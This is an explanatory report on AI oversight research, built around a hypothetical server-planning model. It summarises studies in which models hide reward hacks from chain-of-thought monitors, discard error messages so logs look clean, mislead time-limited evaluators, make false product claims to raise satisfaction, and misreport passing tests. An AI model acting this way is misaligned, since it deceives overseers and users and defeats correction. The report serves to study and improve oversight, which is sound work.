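The penalty changed what the model reported far more than what it did. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it lets the model keep the reward that the shortcut earns. Similarly, if the software company marked down every change for which the supervisor model admitted a risk, the engineers would read about fewer risks over time, whether or not the changes became safer.

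*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on reinforcement learning as inconsistent, because some kinds of training made the reasoning less useful to a monitor and others did not. METR suggests that when a monitor catches a hack, developers should repair the scoring program instead of punishing the model, which removes the reward for the shortcut and leaves the model no reason to conceal it.

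Anthropic has made similar mistakes, and *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains how they could mislead a diagnosis (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). Developers might see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional, because the model had stopped mentioning the intention in its reasoning. In the server case, they would decide that the planner had failed to foresee the lock-up and spend months improving its forecasts. Later models could also pick up the habit if they learn from the affected model's reasoning. The same post notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading the reasoning, which limits the damage to that report's conclusions.

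Written reasoning can leave out what led to an answer even with no such penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) addresses this problem. Conmy (2025) tested for it in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. The apparent cause was a leaning towards "yes" or "no" that did not appear in the arguments. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning.

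Those low rates are reassuring about simple questions asked in good faith, but they are weaker evidence about a model under pressure to keep something out of its reasoning. Some models are good at controlling what they write there. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

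### Rewarding admissions separately

In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession", an account of where it had and hadn't complied with its instructions. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and this score didn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated on a task could therefore keep any reward from cheating and get a little more by admitting it.

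When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved its honesty. This is nearly the opposite of the penalty in Google's run, where staying silent about a flaw earned more reward than disclosing it. But the separation would be easy to lose. If the company later used the confessions to reject server changes and trained the planner on those rejections, the planner would again lose reward for admitting a flaw.

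Confessions also depend on a judge who can tell honest ones from false ones. This is feasible when the transcript shows that the model altered a test. It is much harder when the flaw is a lock-up three months away, because a confession that fits what the judge already believes may score as well as a true one. The human simulator would be good at writing such confessions. A model also can't confess to a flaw it never detected, so a confession that reports no flaws is compatible with a capability failure.

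### Looking inside the network

All of these methods rely on what the model writes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, observes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the most common way to find out what information a model encodes is some variation on asking it. The alternative is to look for the information in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text.

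The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one for the lock-up, the company would run the planner on many past changes with known results and record the activations for each. It would train the probe to separate the changes that caused lock-ups from those that didn't, then test it on changes not used in training. If the probe predicts new lock-ups well and the supervisor model doesn't, the network probably contains information missing from its answers.

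Researchers at EleutherAI have tested this on language models that they trained to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appeared in the question. Simple probes on the middle layers usually still picked out the right answer. This test is easier than finding a forecast that nobody can check, because the researchers knew the right answers and had made the models answer wrongly on purpose.

The problem of the two reporters also applies to probes. If the company trains a probe on the engineers' verdicts because it doesn't have enough real results, the probe may read the part of the network that represents what engineers tend to believe. It would then approve the same changes that fool engineers.

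A probe that predicts lock-ups correctly may be relying on information that the planner never uses. For example, if the maintenance schedule is part of the prompt, traces of it may appear throughout the activations. A probe could then learn that crowded schedules go with lock-ups, even if the planner never uses that connection. The probe can be compared with a second one trained only on the text of the prompt. If the second probe does equally well, the planner's activations have added nothing to the prediction.

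To find out whether the planner uses the information, the company has to change that information and ask for a new proposal. It could keep the prompt the same and adjust the activations so that the probe's forecast switches from "no lock-up" to "lock-up". If the planner then proposes a change that avoids the problem, its planning depends on that information. If the proposal stays the same, the planner may not be using the information, or the adjustment may have been too small, as in the experiments by Le and colleagues, where accuracy recovered only after the adjustment passed a threshold.

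Idle information is still useful. The company could train the supervisor model to report it, or show the probe's forecast to the engineers, and either step might have stopped the faulty change. But the company would have no grounds for saying that the planner took the lock-up into account when it proposed the change.

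## When human evaluators miss what a plan will do

Finding a forecast of the lock-up inside the planner helps only if the engineers who approve the change learn of it and act on it. They can miss the change's effects for reasons unrelated to the network. Nothing they looked at may have shown the lock-up. The code they reviewed may have shown it, but tracing the problem would have taken a week. Or they may have been able to see it only by watching the servers on a busy afternoon three months later.

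### Effects the evaluator never sees

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when an AI system sees everything it does but the person rating it sees only part. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software while the person reads the log. The assistant can discard a command's error messages by adding a few characters to the command, so the log shows no sign that an installation failed.

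In their model, the person works out what probably happened and rates that. Let *s* be the full sequence of events, O(s) the part she sees, and G(s) the return, which is the total reward the events are really worth to her. After seeing O(s), she gives each possible sequence s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The return as it looks to her is the average

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

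Standard training on human feedback assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats G_obs as G and favours the policy that looks best to her on average. The difference between G_obs and G is her overestimation error when G_obs is higher and her underestimation error when it is lower.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with one that is actually best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and makes the person overestimate its return more. It shows *overjustification* if it is worse than the best policy but makes the person underestimate its return less, usually because it puts too much effort into making its work visible. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A system can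 meet either definition without intending to mislead anyone, since both depend only on the person's errors and the size of the returns.

### The installation example in numbers

Suppose the assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success adds 10 points, while failure subtracts 5 if it appears in the log and 6 if it is hidden. If the log mentions only the driver, the person thinks the assistant is as likely to have stopped there as to have hidden a failure.

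A silent log therefore looks worth −2 to her, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure.

| What the assistant does next | Real average return | How it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy in the last row, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator is already quite suspicious, but that doesn't protect her, because with these rewards, discarding errors looks better to her than logging them unless she thinks a log with no errors hides a failure at least five times in six.

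More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and she is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop, which is worth 1 but looks like −4.4 to her. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training now favours an installation that will probably fail, because a logged failure at least shows her that the assistant hid nothing.

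Lang and colleagues proved that if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This amount must be larger for the policy that looks best, because it looks better than the truly best policy but is worth less. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimation lower, which is overjustification, or both.

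The theorem does not show how much harm results. It also assumes unlimited feedback from someone whose choices consistently reflect her beliefs, and real reviewers are less consistent.

### Correcting for what the person believes

If developers know what the person concludes from each log, they can look for rewards that explain her ratings given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation tasks, using the formula to calculate a simulated person's ratings instead of collecting ratings from people. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four versions, while training that accounted for her beliefs produced the right one in three.

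It failed in the version shown in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had set errors to be discarded, so her ratings depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, she gives the same ratings whether both are worth 10, or success with logging is worth 0 and success with errors discarded is worth 20. A system that learns the second pair of values will discard errors. More ratings of the same logs can't correct this, because both pairs of values lead to the same rating for every log she could see.

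Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. One of their three successes also had some ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck. In a second installation task, fewer sequences of events looked alike, and the ratings determined the returns except for a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

They also showed that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs lead only to small mistakes about the returns. Finding out what she believes is harder. Two engineers can draw different conclusions from the same log, and neither has beliefs about every state of a complicated system. For the software company, it is probably easier to show the engineers more of what the planner did than to model what they conclude from a short log.

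### Errors in plain view

Giving evaluators a longer log doesn't help if they don't have time to read it. The evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had all the material they needed but little time. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and were also shown a model's argument for one of the answers. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

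| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

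Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Real people judged the outputs, but the training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement. The programming reward was based on what evaluators did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

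The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540 for the earlier model's, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and were harder to read. In one case, both models wrote a wrong program for the same problem. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3%. The evaluator still accepted the trained model's program, but could easily find the error in the earlier model's because its code was clearly laid out.

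The time limits were the same before and after training, so they can't account for the increase. The experiment did not test whether the evaluators would have done better with an hour. The correct answers about the passages came from groups of people with no time limit, which shows that careful readers could find them, though those readers saw no misleading argument. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

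### People approving and editing plans

Reviewing a plan might make people more critical, especially if they can change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote plans for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm, and an agent carried them out in a simulation. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to use them as they were. About half of each group could check and correct every action as the agent went along.

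Among participants who could not edit, about 87% said they trusted a flawed plan to give a correct outcome, averaged over the three flawed plans. The average for the sound plans was also about 87%. At those rates, approval is almost no evidence that a plan is sound, because flawed plans would be as common among the approved plans as among all the plans.

This somewhat overstates how wrong people were, because the study counted a plan as flawed if it had any defect. The flawed plan for the credit card gave the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so people often had good reason to expect a correct outcome from it.

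The currency plan is a clearer case. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule. The plan never worked as written, but 80% to 89% of the people who had to use it trusted it.

When people could edit the plans, correct outcomes for the currency task rose from none to between 10% and 13%. For the alarm task, where the original plan was sound, they fell from between 89% and 95% to between 75% and 82%. People could improve results when an error became visible during execution. In a travel-planning task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and having people check each action raised the success rate from about 5% to about 23%.

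Participants with more experience of language models trusted the agent more, but they were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. The stakes were low, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Engineers reviewing their own company's servers have more reason to look closely, but they would also have more to read than a short list of steps for setting an alarm.

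### Effects that have not happened yet

No amount of reading lets an engineer watch the servers three months ahead. She has to predict what they will do, and the planner's own description of its change can influence her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this problem in chatbots that advise people on what to buy. They distinguish two values:

- The *foresight value* is how well things will turn out for the user according to the user's own beliefs after the conversation.
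- The *hindsight value* is how well things will turn out according to a separate model of the world, whose predictions do not depend on what the chatbot told the user.

A chatbot rewarded for foresight value can get a higher reward by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. False optimism doesn't raise the hindsight value, because although it may change what the user buys, it doesn't affect the prediction of how well that purchase will work.

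In the shopping set-up, the chatbot can see the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature. Buying a product without it scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and two have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores about 0.77. Liang and colleagues call this score the true utility.

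A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, took the place of people in the training. It played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. When it judged straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. One chatbot, based on Llama 2, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71, with satisfaction measured on a scale from −1 to 1. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 television to a customer who needed 8K resolution, claiming that it had 8K even though the chatbot's information didn't specify the resolution.

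With partial hindsight, the judge learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before giving its verdict. The same Llama 2 model trained this way reached a true utility of 0.18, with satisfaction at 0.41. But the judge still learned nothing about the products the customer hadn't bought, so the chatbot could mislead about those. One chatbot told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. With full hindsight, the judge also had the information to notice this, and satisfaction and utility rose together.

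Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots, both based on Llama 3, on 200 real people. Each participant chatted, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Result with human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate verdicts | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
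|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings gave no useful sign of which chatbot was better. A company that relied on them might even have chosen the one most buyers later regretted.

The researchers also checked the simulated judge against people. In each of ten scenarios, a majority of 30 people preferred the same conversation as the judge. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A judge with only a 75% chance of matching the majority in each scenario would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

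### How far simulated hindsight can reach

A simulator can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would catch the lock-up only if it ran the new code on a day when maintenance and peak traffic coincide.

An imperfect simulator can still help. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model instead of the large one to simulate outcomes, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. The small model made more mistakes, but the chatbot couldn't cause them by what it told the customer. But if a simulator always left out maintenance days, the faulty change would pass every time.

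The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues give a bound on what a judge can miss by looking only *N* steps ahead. As a share of the largest possible difference in total reward, it is at most

γ^(N+1),

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, looking a month ahead could miss up to 73% of that difference, and looking a year ahead could miss up to 2.5%. In the server case, an accurate simulation of the first month would have shown no problem at all.

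Training on simulated outcomes also weakens the protection against reward hacking that comes from rating a plan in advance. In the MONA experiments, reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. A planner trained against a traffic simulator could similarly learn to write changes that work well only in the simulator.

### Giving the evaluator more to go on

All of these studies compare an evaluator's verdict with a better-informed one on the same output. The human study by Liang and colleagues does this most directly, since the same people rated the same conversation before and after learning how it turned out. The software company could do something similar with the faulty server change:

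| What the engineers get in addition | If they now reject the change |
|---|---|
| The full log of what the planner did and tested | The original review left out information they needed |
| Two days for the review instead of an hour | The information was there, but finding it took too long |
| A record of the change running at peak traffic during maintenance | They had no way to see the effect in advance without such a simulation |

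Each version should go to a different group of engineers, because someone who has already approved a change may want to defend that decision, or may guess from being asked again that something is wrong with the change. One group should repeat the original review for comparison.

The engineers should also review changes that are sound under the same conditions, in case the extra help only makes them stricter. The company could test AI critiques in the same way, as another kind of help.

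If a group changes its verdict, the original rating didn't account for something important. The change doesn't show whether the planner or the supervisor model could have supplied the missing information, because the company learned about the lock-up from the outage. If no group changes its verdict, the added material may not have revealed the lock-up, or the engineers may have understood the risk and accepted it. In the second case, the engineers didn't miss anything, and people at the company disagree about how much risk to take.

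### When the model learns from missed errors

Errors that evaluators miss during training can limit what the model can later report. A program that passes the two simple tests earns full reward whether or not it is correct, so the reward doesn't train the model to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The model may then make errors that people can't see, and have no internal sign of them to report.

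*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* applied a probe for detecting flawed programs to the model trained on the two simplest tests, and the probe did little better than chance. A similar probe built by other researchers had scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared. On this measure, 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

This is weak evidence that the model didn't know its programs were wrong. The researchers built the probe from a model's internal activity on two short exchanges in which an AI answers yes or no when asked whether it is helpful. Such a probe may detect when a model knowingly departs from its usual role but miss ordinary mistakes in code. A probe trained on correct and incorrect programs would be a fairer test. If that probe also failed, and fine-tuning couldn't bring out correct verdicts, it would be more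 reasonable to conclude that the model couldn't recognise its errors.

The same thing could happen with forecasts if the engineers repeatedly marked wrong but reassuring ones as accurate. The supervisor model might then give a wrong forecast even if it reported all the information it had.

### Failures that developers notice

Records from everyday work show what people catch outside experiments. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used GPT-5.4 to search the transcripts for breakdowns that the developer had objected to, and found 16,118. Human reviewers checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

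In 38.3% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 22.6% it misreported its own work, for example by saying that a test had passed when it hadn't. (An episode could fall into more than one category.) Only 9.3% of episodes were visibly resolved within the session. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in only 3% did it correct itself unprompted. So developers do catch many errors.

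About 90.5% of the episodes only wasted effort and reduced trust, and just 11 led to damage that was hard to reverse. But these figures cover only what was visible in the conversation. The faulty server change would not be included, because the engineers approved it and the session ended three months before the outage. Tang and colleagues point out that errors that developers fix themselves without saying so are also missing.

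The transcripts also have limited use for diagnosis. Among the episodes of faulty code, about half gave no reliable indication of the cause.

Developers objected less often per message they sent between February 2025 and April 2026. Suppose that agents once made 100 errors over some number of messages, and developers objected to 60. If objections later fall to 40 over the same number of messages, the agents may be making about 67 errors, with developers still noticing 60%, or they may still be making 100, with developers noticing only 40%. Faulty code also became a smaller share of the episodes, which could mean that the code improved or that its bugs became harder to spot.

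Coding agents improved a great deal over that period, so fewer errors probably explain much of the decline. To find out how much, researchers could randomly sample sessions in which nobody objected and have engineers examine the code with plenty of time and a full set of tests. If the share of sessions with serious flaws stayed the same while objections fell, developers would be missing more of those flaws.

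## Experiments that tell the failures apart

To tell the three failures apart, experimenters need tasks where they know how good each plan is. They can repeat the process with one part replaced and check whether the results recover. The software company could build a copy of its servers and test every proposed change on it during maintenance and peak traffic at the same time. The experimenters would use the outcome as the reference value and hide it from both the planner and the engineers.

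| Part to replace | Replacement | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The proposals | Changes from the company's best engineers | The planner wasn't proposing good changes |
| The model's choice among its proposals | The choice that the reference value favours | The model couldn't recognise its best proposal, or nobody had asked it well |
| The help | A specialist's notes in place of the supervisor model's answers | The answers left out something the engineers could have used |
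| The human | More experienced reviewers, who get the same answers | The answers were good enough, but the engineers missed or misread the warning |

Everything else has to stay the same. If the company brings in specialists and a better supervisor model at the same time, it can't tell which helped.

Replacing one part of a planner is more informative when performance recovers than when it doesn't, because two parts may be at fault together. When Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's self-criticism with a sound checker, success rose from 55% to 87% in ordinary block stacking but only from 0% to 8% in the version with misleading names. The checker couldn't help much in the second version because GPT-4 proposed so few good plans.

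### Dividing the shortfall into four gaps

Best-of-N sampling can measure how much each part contributes. Saunders and colleagues used it to compare a model's answers, verdicts and critiques. This report extends their method to plans and to overseers with and without help.

The planner writes N plans for a task, and everyone chooses from the same N. Five reference values matter:

- V_known is the value of the best plan that anyone knows of, whoever wrote it.
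- V_sample is the value of the best of the N plans.
- V_model is the value of the plan that the model picks.
- V_help is the value of the plan that the overseer picks with AI help.
- V_alone is the value of the plan that the overseer picks without help.

The total shortfall of an overseer working alone is

V_known − V_alone = (V_known − V_sample) + (V_sample − V_model) + (V_model − V_help) + (V_help − V_alone).

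The equation always holds, because the three values in the middle cancel. It is useful because each bracket calls for different work.

Suppose the best known server change is worth 100, and the planner writes four changes worth 90, 80, 60 and 40. The model picks the one worth 80. The engineers pick the one worth 60 if the supervisor model helps them and the one worth 40 if it doesn't.

| Gap | Calculation | Size | What it measures |
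|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal gap | 100 − 90 | 10 | Proposal failure: a better change exists, but the planner didn't write it |
| Judgement gap | 90 − 80 | 10 | Capability failure: the model didn't recognise its own best change |
| Reporting gap | 80 − 60 | 20 | Evaluation failure that remains with help: the model's judgement didn't reach the engineers or didn't persuade them |
| Help gap | 60 − 40 | 20 | Evaluation failure that the help already repairs |

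The gaps add up to 60. Engineers who already have the supervisor model face a shortfall of 40, and the reporting gap accounts for half of that, so the company should probably start there. A planner that also wrote the change worth 100 might make no difference if the engineers kept picking the one worth 60.

One task is too few to learn much from, so the company needs to average the results over many. It should also include "leave the servers alone" as an option every time. Otherwise, an engineer who would rather reject all four changes can't show that preference.

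### How the gaps can mislead

Some of the gaps can be negative. The reporting gap is negative when engineers with help choose better than the model, perhaps because they know that a large customer is about to move its traffic. The help gap is negative when the help does harm. If the engineers would have picked the change worth 80 on their own, but the supervisor model's answers led them to the one worth 60, the help gap is −20 and the total shortfall is 20. That looks much better than 60, although the planner is the same and the help now makes things worse. The proposal gap is negative only if the planner beats the best known plan, in which case the planner's plan becomes the new best known plan. The judgement gap can't be negative, because no choice from the N plans can beat the best of them.

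Weak elicitation inflates the judgement gap. If someone asks the model for a quick verdict and it picks the change worth 60, the judgement gap grows from 10 to 30 and the reporting gap shrinks from 20 to zero. The company would then try to improve the model's forecasts, even though the model could already make better ones. A large judgement gap is credible only after the company has tried the better prompts, tools and fine-tuning that it would use to look for hidden planning ability.

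The choice of N also affects how the total gap is split between the proposal gap and the judgement gap. Suppose a good change is worth 100, any other is worth 0, and each sample has a 2% chance of being good. With one sample, the proposal gap averages 98 and the judgement gap is zero, because there is only one option. With a hundred samples, the proposal gap falls to about 13. But if the model can only pick at random, the judgement gap rises to about 85, so the total is still 98 and the planner is no better or worse than before. The company should use the N it would use in service, or report the gaps for several values of N.

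Zhou and colleagues found that checkers caught a smaller share of the errors in solutions from stronger models. A better planner might therefore shrink the proposal gap but make it harder for the engineers to choose well.

### Sandwiching

The best-known design of this kind uses a model whose ability falls between those of two groups of people. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that had learned from much medical text but tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user might. People without medical training would try to get good advice from it, and doctors would judge the result.

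The non-experts may use any help except the experts'. Cotra agreed with a commenter that training should use no data from the experts, because success could otherwise come from the experts' knowledge rather than the method of supervision. The experts provide the reference value at the end.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. People answered exam questions from many subjects and questions about short stories they had only five minutes to look through. They either worked alone or could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

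| Who answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, with the best of the prompts tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The help gap is 18 percentage points for the exam questions and 28 for the stories. The reporting gap is negative because people with the model did about 10 points better than the model alone. They may have added their own reasoning, gotten more from the model than a single prompt did, or both. Some participants asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

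Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned if it is capable of a task but does badly when simply asked to do it, much as in the Codex test. They took the improvement when a person worked with the model as preliminary evidence of some misalignment. That is reasonable, but the person could have produced the same improvement by spotting the model's arithmetic mistakes, without bringing out any hidden ability.

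The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants for each set. The researchers left out one participant from each set who did better alone than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers never do. Even when the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions.

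*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which none of the more elaborate kinds of help tested had an overall advantage over letting people consult the model. The model was already very accurate, which left little room for improvement. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a task closer to planning. A user with little knowledge of software steers a model that writes a product requirements document, which sets out what a program should do, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the document.

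### Missing information and missing ability

An overseer can misjudge a plan because she lacks a fact or because she can't work out what the facts imply. The experimenter can separate these causes by giving her the missing fact. If an engineer rejects the server change once she reads the maintenance schedule, she lacked information, but if she still approves it, she needs help working out what the schedule implies.

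Much of the evidence comes from experiments on debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In standard consultancy, the experimenter assigns the model the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created a pure information gap between the debaters and the judge. The debaters had read a short story and could quote from it, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments.

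| What the judge gets | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that read the whole story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so it could answer them when it had the information. Debate recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy that AI judges lost by not having the story. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where no one argued against a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

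Those results don't show whether debate also helps a judge who has all the facts but reasons less well than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested gaps in both information and reasoning on nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked the source text, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

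When the researchers also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, the judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the consultant's mistakes along with its successes. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but slightly worse at accepting a right choice.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a fully informed judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it was right and why, and a weaker model acted as the judge. The judge's score was the average of its performance on right answers and its performance on wrong ones, so it couldn't score well by always saying "correct".

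Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, compared with having the judge hear only the proposer. It made no difference in the other two. In the pairings where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

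In the pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. They describe this as a failure to use the critic's information, but because these critics were no better than the judge, more careful checking might not have helped much. Pairing the same judges with a much better critic would show whether they can use a critic's information.

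All five models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help. This generation–verification gap therefore wasn't enough to make critiques helpful, and the critic also needed information that the judge didn't have.

### Replacing the judge

AI judges are cheaper than people, and many experiments use them as substitutes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this substitution by giving human and AI judges the same debates. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, which covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about.

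Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When a group voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individuals who had read a debate were still wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The starting figures are low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

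The AI judges showed no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Because the debates were the same, the different results must come from the judges. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had much less to gain, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people are better at following a debate.

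The best kind of help may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. The collaborative format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for the two stronger ones. A company that tests its review process with a weak AI judge could therefore choose a format that works worse for its engineers.

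### When the planner trains against its overseer

The company has to measure the gaps again after training, because training changes which plans the planner writes. The planner may learn to write plans that its overseer misjudges.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* uses best-of-N sampling to imitate this pressure with relatively little compute. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers could then select harder for solutions that convinced the judge, or for critiques that made a solution less convincing, without generating new samples.

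On programming questions, stronger selection without a critic made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference to accuracy.

Arcadia Alignment also checked whether the critics helped only by adding computation. They gave the model that wrote the solutions as much extra computation for thinking as the debates had used. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs. The main results come from only 28 questions. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one.

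In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on hard maths problems, with rewards from three different sources. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout. The comparison is imperfect because training with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on writing solutions.

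| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weak judge, which reads the solution | 72.6% |
| The weak judge, which also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the correct answers raised the peak by 4.7 points, which estimates how much flawed ratings had lowered it. The critic recovered 45% of that loss. The remaining errors, on nearly 23% of problems, occurred even with correct ratings, so better oversight of the final answers would probably not have removed them.

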